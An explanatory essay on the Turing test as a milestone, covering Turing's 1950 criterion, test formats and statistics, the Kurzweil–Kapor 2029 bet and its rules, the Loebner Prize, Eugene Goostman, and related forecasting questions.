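# The Turing test as a milestone: the public bets, the chatbot experiments, and whether the test has been passed

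## What is the Turing test, and what counts as passing it?

In the Turing test, people converse by text with hidden partners and try to tell the machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" Philosophers have argued since then about whether passing would be evidence of thought, and since 2002 people have bet money on when a machine will pass. Settling these bets requires a rule for what counts as passing, which Turing only partly specified.

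The judge asks the questions (Turing and many later writers say "interrogator"). The witnesses are the hidden partners, and a human foil is a human witness who competes with the machine to seem human.

### The imitation game

Turing complained that defining "machine" and "think" by how people use the words would reduce the matter to an opinion poll, so he described a game instead.

A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a judge (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions them both and receives typed answers, so that their voices don't reveal their sex. At the end, the judge must say which one is the man. The man tries to mislead the judge. If asked about the length of his hair, for example, he might claim that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought that her best strategy was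 probably to tell the truth, although insisting that she is the real woman does little good, since the man can type the same thing.

Turing then has a machine take the man's place and asks whether the judge will decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. He substitutes this question for "Can machines think?" The judge may raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchanges, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and adds 34,957 to 70,764, answering 105,621 after about thirty seconds. The correct sum is 105,721. A fast, flawless answer would give a machine away, so imitating a person includes being slow and making mistakes.

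Turing treated passing the test as evidence that a machine could think, but not as a requirement for thinking. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking and still differ so much from a human that a judge would spot it at once.

The paper is less clear about whether the machine, like the man before it, should pose as a woman. Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in the 2004 collection *The Essential Turing*, thought this unlikely. Later in the paper Turing has a man play part B, and in 1952 he described the machine's task as pretending to be a man. On the standard reading, which modern experimenters have generally followed, the judge has to say which witness is human.

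### The criterion, the prediction and the "30% rule"

The criterion in the 1950 paper compares how often judges are wrong in two games. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads it as saying that a machine does well if it fools judges at least as often as the man does in the man–woman game. If judges get the man–woman game wrong 40% of the time, the machine must fool them at least 40% of the time. If men fool judges in only 15% of games, the machine needs only 15%. Experimenters therefore can't know the pass mark without also running the man–woman game, and few have done so.

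Several pages later, Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore fool the judge at least 30% of the time. Turing doesn't call this a pass in that passage, and it would be an odd pass mark, since a judge who is right 70% of the time is doing much better than guessing.

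Turing's remarks two years later are also evidence against reading the forecast as a pass mark. Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952) debated the test in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. If he regarded 30% as a pass, he must have pushed the date back by half a century in those two years.

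The University of Reading nonetheless treated the forecast as a rule in June 2014, when it ran a contest at the Royal Society in London. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old boy, convinced 10 of the 30 judges (33%) that it was human. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that the test had been passed for the first time, and gave the pass mark as being mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. Two days later Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) repeated the figure. Ten judges was the minimum needed to exceed 30%.

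Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organisers mistook Turing's prediction for a way of scoring the game. Turing's text strongly supports their objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *The Turing Test*, makes the same distinction, and treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as "adjustable parameters" that Turing fixed only for his forecast. It also gives the small size of the 2014 trial as a reason to doubt that the result bore out even the forecast. A program named PC Therapist had fooled half of its judges in a similar one-off contest in 1991.

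### What Turing left open

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, concludes that there is no single Turing test, only various Turing-like tests. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) makes the related argument that the imitation game is an illustrative device within Turing's larger case, since he offered several variants rather than one fixed protocol. Temtsin and colleagues instead treat his text as a set of instructions and try to follow them exactly. Whoever is right about Turing's intentions, anyone running an experiment or drafting a bet has to settle details he left open, and those choices can make the test much easier or much harder.

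**Duration.** Turing mentioned five minutes of questioning in his forecast, but he never required a time limit for the test, according to the entry on it in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so judges might play until they were sure. More time lets a judge ask more questions and return to an earlier answer to check it. Temtsin and colleagues add that a time limit may push people towards simpler lines of questioning, and that a chatbot can use up a fixed period with long replies. Turing also did not say how many games to play, though a machine may succeed in a single short game by luck.

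**The judges.** Turing's forecast was about an "average" judge, and in 1952 he said that the judges should not be experts on machines. He gave no further guidance on whom to recruit or how to motivate them. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary person passing the time may never ask anything that separates a machine from a human, whereas an AI expert will look for known weaknesses, so the same program could pass with one judge and fail with the other.

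Turing wanted the human foil, the person the judge compares with the machine, to help the judge, but he did not say who that person should be. When a judge has to choose between the two, a curt or bored foil makes the machine look better, and an articulate one who knows what machines do badly makes it look worse. Turing was more specific in 1948, when he described an earlier version of the game in which a player faces either a human or a chess program that someone works through with pencil and paper. He specified that the human players be "rather poor", presumably because the program did not play very well.

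What judges and witnesses know beforehand can affect the result. A judge who expects a machine reads the answers differently from one who does not. Students at the same university can quiz a witness about the campus, which strangers on the internet cannot do. The machine's cover story also changes what judges expect, because people forgive gaps in a foreign teenager that they would not forgive in an adult native speaker. Turing would probably have allowed such a cover story. He told the BBC audience that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human.

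At least three pass marks are in use: the 30% from Turing's forecast, judges' error rate in a game where a man poses as a woman, and 50%, the rate at which a judge would err by guessing. A machine that fools judges in 35% of games meets the first mark but not the third. It meets the second only if men posing as women fool judges no more often.

### Two-party and three-party tests

In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine and says which is the human. Turing used this form in his 1950 paper. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing described a version of this in 1952, with a jury instead of a single judge.

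The two forms of the test are scored differently. A two-party experiment measures the share of conversations in which judges called the machine human, which means little without knowing how often the same judges called real people human. A three-party experiment measures the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%, and a win rate of 30% means that the judges were right in the other 70% of games.

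The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons why the three-party form is likely to be harder for a machine. First, the judge can compare its answers with a real person's, while a two-party judge has only a mental picture of how people talk. Second, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. A trusting judge who calls every witness human would pass every machine in a two-party test. In a three-party test, the same judge has to reject one witness, so general trustfulness no longer helps the machine.

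Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tried the same small language model in both forms of the test. They gave it a persona prompt, written instructions on what kind of person to play and how to write. Judges with one chat window were right in 18 of 41 conversations (44%), and judges with two windows in 22 of 31 (71%). Without the persona prompt, the figures were 68% and 93%. The second window can't be credited with the whole difference, because those judges also had five minutes instead of two, could earn a bonus for a right answer, and had to get through a short quiz on the instructions first.

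The two-party form can also be harder for the machine than the three-party form. Turing worried that two-party jurors, afraid of looking foolish, might call every witness a machine "without proper consideration", and even a perfect imitation would then fail. In the three-party form, the judge divides the time between two conversations, so a five-minute test leaves perhaps half as much time for questioning the machine.

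### Passing by failing to find a difference

Experimenters who use the 50% mark usually count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Most experiments set out to show that a difference exists, but here the machine passes if the experiment fails to find one. A machine whose true win rate is below 50% can therefore pass because the experiment was too weak to detect the shortfall.

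In a small experiment, judges can fail to show that they beat chance even when they can tell the machine from a human more often than not. If a machine performs exactly as Turing forecast, judges are right 70% of the time. In a test of 20 games, they need at least 15 right answers to show that they beat chance by the usual 5% standard, and they will fall short in about 58% of such experiments. A recent variant of the game had the same problem. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could pass for a particular person among that person's friends. The judges picked the real person over the model in 13 of 20 rounds, and the model over a human impostor in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues rightly avoid drawing strong conclusions from them.

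Playing more games fixes that problem, but it doesn't help if the judges aren't paying attention. If they all click at random to collect the fee, every machine scores about 50%, no matter how many games the judges play.

Experimenters therefore include a weak chatbot as a control, one that judges should be able to identify as a machine. The usual choice is ELIZA, a simple rule-based program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. The term "ELIZA effect", the tendency of people to attribute humanlike qualities to very simple programs, comes from it. Weizenbaum never meant ELIZA as a candidate for the Turing test. But if judges reliably spot it and cannot spot a newer model under the same conditions, random clicking does not explain the newer model's score.

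In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, ELIZA won 23% of the time, significantly below chance. This puts a rough upper bound on how often judges were guessing. Guessers pick the machine half the time, so even if all of ELIZA's wins came from guessing, no more than 46% of its games were guesses. If guessing was equally common in the other games, it would have shrunk a real difference between human and machine by almost half, but not hidden it. The ELIZA control cannot show that the judges were sensitive to small differences, since someone who can spot a program from the 1960s may still miss something that an expert would catch in an hour.

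Rahimov and colleagues consider the control result a bad sign, since in a sound experiment far more than three-quarters of judges should recognize ELIZA as a machine. Jones and Bergen reply, in effect, that many of those errors were not careless. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

Guessing cannot explain a win rate well above 50% in a large sample, because judges who pick the machine more often than the person are responding to some difference between them. Rahimov and colleagues see such a score as another sign of a faulty experiment, arguing that a perfect imitation of a human should tie with a human. That would follow if all people seemed equally human in a text chat, but Jones and Bergen argue that they do not. Judges might consistently prefer one real person over another, and a machine can be more convincing than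 the particular person it is compared with.

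## What did Kurzweil and Kapor bet on in 2002?

Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor made the best-known bet on the Turing test, and they had to write their own version of the test to settle details Turing had left open. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who developed early machines for scanning text and reading it aloud, had predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass by 2029. Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, doubted that anyone could foresee when a computer would pass, or whether one ever would.

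Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *By 2029 no computer*, bet on the prediction that "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor made the prediction and Kurzweil bet against it. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that he co-founded, as The Daily Dot reported in 2014. If Kurzweil wins, the money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

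The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager as the first entry on its Long Bets site. The foundation holds the money, can call for a test, and appoints the people who run one if Kurzweil and Kapor can't or won't.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test under the bet's own rules by the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. A chatbot's success in someone else's experiment therefore doesn't decide the bet by itself. The detailed terms include all of 2029, although "by 2029" could be read as excluding that year.

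### The rules

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them on April 9, 2002, as *A Wager on the Turing Test*. He wrote in it that Turing had been "very specifically nonspecific" about how to run the test.

A committee of three people runs each test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone in their place, and together they choose a third member who can represent a "middle ground" position. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses. If either man is unavailable, the foundation also finds his substitute, and must look for the person who best represents the views in his 2002 essay.

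The committee picks the judges and the human foils, writes their instructions, specifies the equipment and decides how to break its own deadlocks. Its main duty is to prevent cheating. Where the rules don't cover something, it is supposed to follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can, though the paper offers limited guidance. The rules do not require the judges to know anything about AI and leave the choice to the committee's best judgment. Kapor's essay assumes a smart judge who is determined to expose the machine, while Kurzweil's assumes a competent one. If the two men disagreed about whether to recruit AI researchers, the third member would probably have the deciding vote.

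Each trial has three judges, three human foils and one computer. The judges should not know the foils, personally or by reputation. The computer may use any technology except biological neurons.

The definition of a human is stricter. It covers only people as the word was understood in 2001, without genetic enhancement or help from machine intelligence, whether from an implant or an external computer. In 2002 this may have looked like a precaution against cyborgs. Today it also excludes a foil who asks a chatbot to suggest replies, or a judge who asks one whether a machine wrote a transcript.

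Each judge interviews each of the four witnesses for two hours by text, as in instant messaging. That is eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A test session has at least three trials, so it takes at least 72 hours of interviews. Jones and Bergen's judges, by comparison, had five minutes to split between two witnesses.

The computer and the foils are all supposed to respond in as human a way as possible, but they don't have to tell the truth and may invent a life history. Kurzweil regarded this as a handicap for the computer, which has no childhood to talk about and must invent one. A foil can remember where he went to school, but the computer has to make up a past and keep it consistent for two hours, while the judge can return to any detail.

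Kurzweil, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation may call a session before 2029, and whoever calls it selects or provides the computer. Kurzweil or a committee member who wants an early session must pay for it or raise the money. The foundation can refuse to run more than two early sessions if it finds more too burdensome. A final session follows in 2029, and the rules do not specify who pays for it.

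Kurzweil and Kapor can change these rules by agreement, and the committee can change them if either man is unavailable. They can change a rule only if they find it inconsistent, unfair, infeasible, or contrary to Turing's intent, which the rules describe as "determining human-level intelligence in a machine".

### How a computer passes

After the interviews, each judge decides whether each of the four witnesses is human or machine, then ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must be called human by at least two of the three judges. Its median rank must also equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

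The ranking limits the effect of overly trusting judges, much as the forced choice does in a three-party test. A judge may call all four witnesses human but must still rank one of them last.

A computer can win the vote and fail on the ranking. Suppose that the three judges rank the witnesses as follows:

| Witness | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
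| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose also that judges 1 and 2 call the computer human, which is enough to win the vote. Judge 2 also ranks it as more human than two of the foils. But the computer still fails the trial, because its median rank has to match or beat those of at least two foils, and its median of 2 matches only foil C's.

With only three judges, luck matters a great deal. If the computer fools each judge independently with probability *q*, it fools exactly two of them with probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*), because any one of the three could be the judge it doesn't fool. It fools all three with probability *q*³. Its chance of winning the vote is the sum, 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which is 0.22 when *q* is 0.3, 0.50 when *q* is 0.5, and 0.78 when *q* is 0.7.

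The *q* of a perfect imitation of a human depends on how the judges guess. If they toss a coin for each witness, they call the computer human half the time, so *q* is 0.5. If they know that exactly one of the four witnesses is a machine and each pick one at random, *q* is 0.75, and the computer wins the vote in 84% of trials.

The ranking condition is harder to meet. If the judges cannot tell the computer from the foils and rank the four witnesses at random, the computer meets the condition in 9 trials out of 16, or 56%. (The figure would be half, except that ties count in the computer's favour.) If each judge also gives a verdict of "machine" only to the witness ranked last, the computer's chance of passing the whole trial is also 56%, because a computer that loses the vote fails the ranking too. At least two judges must have ranked it last, so its median rank is 1, the lowest, and no foil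 can have a median that low. A machine exactly as convincing as the foils would therefore fail about 44% of its trials.

The number of trials the computer has to pass therefore matters, but the rules don't specify it. They require only that a session include at least three trials. If the trials are independent, the machine just described has a 92% chance of passing at least one of three, a 59% chance of passing at least two, and an 18% chance of passing all three. The conditions for passing apply to a single trial, so Kurzweil could argue that one success is enough. Kapor could answer that there would then be little reason to require three. The committee would do well to settle this before the trials begin.

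Repeated sessions help Kurzweil in the same way, because he needs only one computer to pass one session. A machine with a 30% chance of passing any given session has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three, again assuming the sessions are independent. Kurzweil can also wait for a better machine before he calls a session. But the cost of a session and the foundation's right to stop after two early ones limit how often he can try.

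### Why Kapor expected to win

Kapor begins his essay by describing how broad the test is. A judge may ask about art, science, personal history or relationships, and may look for unusual connections between them. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy*, because both depend on recalling facts. He thought it far less likely that a computer could put things together in new ways as people do, and he thought those who expected this tended to underrate people.

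Kapor's main argument is that computers lack human experience. People have bodies and learn by acting on the world around them. Their emotions shape what they can think, and they can reflect on themselves. A computer has no body, senses or feelings, so a clever judge can probe for the experiences it has never had. Even a machine with an entire library's knowledge might fail the test when the judge asked about the smell of something.

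Kurzweil expected machines to acquire much of their knowledge by reading. Kapor answered that most of what people know about physical and emotional experience is tacit, meaning that they know it but cannot put it into words, so a machine could not learn it from what people have written.

This is the most interesting argument in the essay, but it is weaker than it looks. The human foils also communicate only by text, so anything people cannot express will be missing from their answers too. Kapor's argument works only if tacit knowledge affects what people type even when they can't state it. That is plausible, since someone who has carried a full bucket up a flight of stairs can answer an odd question about doing so without ever having read the answer. But how much of this knowledge leaves traces in writing, and whether a machine that has read enough could pick it up from them, are empirical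 questions.

Kapor also pointed to AI's record. In the 1950s, programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems raised hopes that later work did not fulfill. In the 1980s, businesses invested heavily in expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists in particular fields. The systems proved fragile and worked only in narrow domains, and the boom collapsed.

Kapor was equally doubtful about Kurzweil's plan to build a machine that works like a brain. Nobody had shown that running the brain's algorithms would be enough to reproduce what people do when they are conscious. The brain is also closely tied to the hormone system, which regulates emotion and, through emotion, thought. Scientists had already abandoned their comparison of the brain to a telephone switchboard, and Kapor expected them to abandon the comparison to a computer too.

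### Why Kurzweil expected to win

Kurzweil made two separate claims: that a machine would pass by 2029, and that passing would show it had human-level intelligence.

Kurzweil argued that passing the test would show human-level intelligence because written language can cover every aspect of being human. A competent judge can jump between basic knowledge, current events, and the witness's history and feelings. He believed that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed test, but he gave little argument for this. If he was wrong, a machine could win him the bet without having the intelligence he was predicting. He did not claim that passing would prove consciousness, for which he thought there could be no objective test.

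Kurzweil's case for the date has a hardware part and a software part. For the hardware, he estimated the capacity of a human brain at 20 million billion operations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 operations per connection per second. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that capacity before 2020. He thought transistors would stop shrinking in about fifteen years, when their key parts would be only a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits would then take over, much as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

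Kurzweil considered software the harder problem. He proposed to solve it by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out each region's methods and rebuilding them in a machine. By his count, scientists had already done this for two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Brain-scanning tools were improving exponentially, and he expected that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and observe the connections up close. He concluded that people would understand the brain well enough to recreate its powers "well within thirty years".

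Kurzweil replied to those who thought the brain too complex for this by arguing that its initial design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome, without its repetitions, contains about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. In his view, the rest of the brain's complexity comes from learning, so a machine would need an education too. It could learn much faster than a child, partly by reading all of human literature and millions of websites.

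In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) agreed that emotion is at least as basic as cognition, and called responding to it the most complex thing that people do. But he argued that engineers could still reproduce it, because the brain does most of that work and the hormone system is far simpler and slower. He also expected machines to have bodies, real or virtual. On consciousness, he argued that the Turing test measures performance, and he saw no reason why a machine could not model itself and its relations with others. He agreed with Kapor that expert systems had failed, but thought their failure was evidence against programming with logical rules, not against AI in general.

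Kurzweil found one objection most compelling, that most experience is not book learning. He answered that machines with bodies would learn by dealing with people directly, and could watch vast numbers of people interact in virtual reality over the web. He accepted that an AI would still have a different history from a human's and would have to defend a fictional one, which is harder than defending a true one. An AI would therefore have to surpass human intelligence to pass for human, and he bet that it would.

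Events have not followed the route Kurzweil described, which was to rebuild the brain region by region. In Coconote's *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future*, a transcript of his appearance at the South by Southwest festival in March 2024, he said that the brain uses different methods for different functions but that large language models don't need to. He said they need enough connections and enough data, much of it collected from the web.

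It is also a problem for Kapor's argument that language models learned to converse mainly from written text, which he thought could not supply the necessary knowledge. His prediction about tacit knowledge may still prove right for a two-hour interview with a determined judge, which is a much harder test than an ordinary chat.

### What the two men have said since

As of December 2026, there is no sign that anyone has held a session under the bet's rules or that either man has conceded. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*, asked forecasters on the website Metaculus to predict the outcome of the bet. The question was still open in October 2025, when forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

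Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had passed the test. In a statement that Integral Options (2014) reposted, he complained of an "era of premature announcements". *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. Kapor does not seem to have said publicly whether language models have changed his mind about tacit knowledge, or whether he still expects to win.

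Kurzweil has often discussed the test and has stood by his 2029 prediction. In 2022, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that language models had already convinced some people (*Ray Kurzweil*). He added that a test of about 15 minutes, a length he attributed to Turing, would not be enough. (Turing's forecast mentioned five minutes.) In June 2024, the radio programme Science Friday asked him whether a machine might pass before 2029. He saw no reason to change his prediction but said that it "probably will happen sooner" (*'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024). In September 2026, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that he still stood by his forecast of about 2029 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*).

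Kurzweil expects people to accept only gradually that a machine has passed the test. At South by Southwest he predicted two or three years of claims that a machine had passed before everyone accepted it. The podcast host Leo Laporte asked him about the Kapor bet in an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025). There Kurzweil gave a longer period, saying that he had expected about five years of such claims, that they had now begun, and that by 2029 everybody would believe that machines had passed.

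That may be a good forecast of public opinion, but under the rules Kurzweil could lose even if almost everyone believed that machines had passed, if no computer had got through a session. He also told Laporte that the Turing test was not very well defined. This is a fair comment on Turing's paper, but much less fair of the test that he and Kapor agreed on, which Laporte had asked about. The interviewer at South by Southwest had also reminded him that he had a very specific definition and asked when a machine would meet it. Kurzweil replied that the Turing test was "actually not that significant" and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) mattered much more.

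In 2002 Kurzweil had presented the test as the way to recognize human-level intelligence. He now treats AGI as a separate and more important milestone, though he expects both by 2029. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Kurzweil had pushed back his AGI date, Kurzweil emailed him a correction, which Marcus published in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (2024). In it, Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. The following year he gave Laporte a stricter definition, under which AGI must be able to do what experts in every field can do, all at once. Neither definition affects the bet, since a machine could pass for an ordinary person for two hours without being an expert in anything.

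Superhuman ability might even count against a machine in the test. Kurzweil told Laporte that a machine that did four days' work in 40 seconds would obviously be a computer, so it "has to dumb itself down" to pass. According to Wink's summary, his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, makes the same point. In 2002 Kurzweil had worried about whether a machine could invent a convincing human past. By 2025 he thought a consistent personality was one of the things still missing, but said "we're getting there".

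## What other prizes and forecasting questions used the test as a milestone?

In 1990, before Kurzweil and Kapor made their bet, Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, set up a yearly prize for the program that judges found most human. He also offered much larger awards for any program that they couldn't tell from a person. The contest ran from 1991 to 2019. Forecasters later adopted one of the larger awards, the silver medal, as a standard for machine intelligence, and some of their questions stayed open after the contest ended.

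### The Loebner Prize

The first contest took place on November 8, 1991, at the Computer Museum in Boston. The prize committee, chaired by Daniel Dennett, included Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of ELIZA. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), the committee knew that no program of the time had any chance in an open conversation. It therefore limited each program and human foil to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The judges and foils had answered a newspaper advertisement, and none had special expertise in computer science.

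Ten judges each spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. The committee had planned on fifteen minutes and four people, but some of the rented computers failed. Each judge ranked the eight from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The two people had the best average ranks. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist did best among the programs and won $1,500, and five of the ten judges put it on the human side of the line. Judges put the other five programs there in only three of fifty cases. Three judges thought one of the people, a woman who talked about Shakespeare, was a machine, at least one of them because she seemed to know too much.

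Shieber, a computer scientist who served as a referee that day, thought that PC Therapist owed its success to its topic, "whimsical conversation". The program worked much like ELIZA, reacting to keywords and repeating the judge's words with the pronouns changed. When the result was nonsense, a judge could take it for whimsy. Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, who may also ignore a question or change the subject.

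The contest's rules made this trick hard to expose. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this counted as trickery, and so did Weintraub's next idea, asking the same question several times. The scoring probably also added an error or two. The committee had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were, so any judge who mistook a human for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a human.

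Shieber also thought the prize came much too early. He compared it with the Kremer prize, which in 1959 offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-eight course. A team won it in 1977. In Shieber's view, a prize helps only if it has a clear purpose and the task is just beyond what engineers can already do. Human conversation was far beyond what they could do in 1991, so entrants had more to gain from tricks than from research.

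Other critics were harsher. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the Loebner Prize a publicity stunt and offered a reward to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. The critics also included a winner, Jason Hutchens, whose program HeX won in 1996. He described his approach in his paper *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997). In a passage reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, he objected that the imitation game depends only on fooling people, which "can be very easy to achieve".

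Some of these complaints applied less to later contests. The organisers dropped the restriction on topics in 1995, and from 2010 they gave each judge 25 minutes to talk to a program and a human side by side. The best program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. There was also a $25,000 silver award for a program that judges could not tell from a human in a text conversation, and a $100,000 gold award for one that could also handle images and sound. Nobody won either award. Stern (2005) wrote in *It's That Time of Year Again* that the silver medal would be "at risk" that year, but believed that no entrant had ever won more than bronze. In 2008 the winner, Elbot, fooled three of twelve judges in five-minute sessions.

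The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the format of the 2018 final from archived pages. The final had four judges, four programs and four human foils. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes, and a program that fooled half of the judges would have won the silver medal. The post points out that even a perfect imitation would sometimes lose by bad luck. If each judge guessed at random, the program would fool fewer than two of the four 31% of the time. A weaker program that fooled each judge 30% of the time, as in Turing's forecast, would have a 35% chance of winning silver.

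Steve Worswick, who won the Loebner Prize in 2018 with a chatbot named Mitsuku, thought that too much knowledge would count against a program. He wrote that someone who gives the exact population of Norway doesn't sound very human, and that "no idea" is a more human answer but not an intelligent one.

In 2019 the organisers moved the contest to Swansea and dropped the humans whom judges had compared with the programs, so it was no longer a Turing test. Members of the public chatted with seventeen programs, knowing they were all machines, and voted for their favourites. The prize was defunct by 2020.

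### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that the University of Reading said had passed the test in June 2014, had competed in earlier contests. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began developing it in Saint Petersburg in 2001, and it came second for the Loebner Prize in 2005 and 2008. They presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would forgive its bad English and the gaps in its knowledge. It fooled 29% of its judges at a contest in 2012 and 33% in 2014, an increase of only about four percentage points, but enough to pass the organisers' 30% mark.

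Kevin Warwick, the cybernetics professor who organised the 2014 event, acknowledged that people had made similar claims before. In the University of Reading's announcement, he argued that this contest was different because it had more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier one, outsiders had verified it, and nobody had set the topics in advance.

Shieber replied within days in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). He objected that the judges had done better than chance. He then learned from Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist and one of the judges, that the five minutes covered two conversations at once. The system was also slow to respond. Hunsberger estimated that a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each witness, hardly enough to follow up on an odd answer.

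The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his chat with the program in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it couldn't choose right now. It said a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs, and later gave the same answer for an ant. Anyone who asked such questions would have exposed it in a minute or two, so the result probably reflects the judges' questions more than the program's ability. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that Murray Shanahan, a professor there, also disputed in press interviews the claim that the program had passed.

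People around the world took the news to mean that Kurzweil had won his bet, and wrote to congratulate him. Kurzweil answered that the announcement was premature. He thought that giving the program the persona of a child with poor English restricted the conversation, contrary to what Warwick said, and that naive judges were quite likely to be fooled in five minutes. His own chat with the program had not impressed him. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, it said it had forgotten the number. It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it.

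In his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil had predicted that "knowledgeable observers, probably including myself" would reject early claims that a machine had passed the test. In any case, the organisers had not run the contest under the rules of his bet with Kapor.

### Forecasting questions based on the silver medal

Metaculus, which hosts a question on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, publishes written conditions, called resolution criteria, for settling each of its questions. Several questions depend on the Loebner silver medal or a similar test, and some became awkward to settle when the Loebner contest ended.

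The clearest example is Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). The question opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest, and only five people made forecasts. Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" in March 2025, by which time no organiser remained to award the medal.

Far more people (791) made forecasts on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* In December 2024 the question was closed to new predictions but not yet resolved, and it is unclear whether Metaculus has resolved it since. Metaculus also asked how much time would separate the silver test from artificial general intelligence, in *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020). That question was still open in November 2025, and its answer depends on when the silver test is passed.

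The best-known question of this group is about "weakly general AI". Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. A single system has to do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily do:

- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to;
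- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so four specialised programs joined together would not qualify. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example.

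Any test "of the type" will do, so this question avoids the fate of the medal question. But the criteria leave room for argument because they do not say which Loebner contest to copy or how often a machine must succeed to pass "reliably". Over the years, Loebner judges had anything from a few minutes to 25. No one has to run a test, because a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria is enough. If people dispute the statement, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote.

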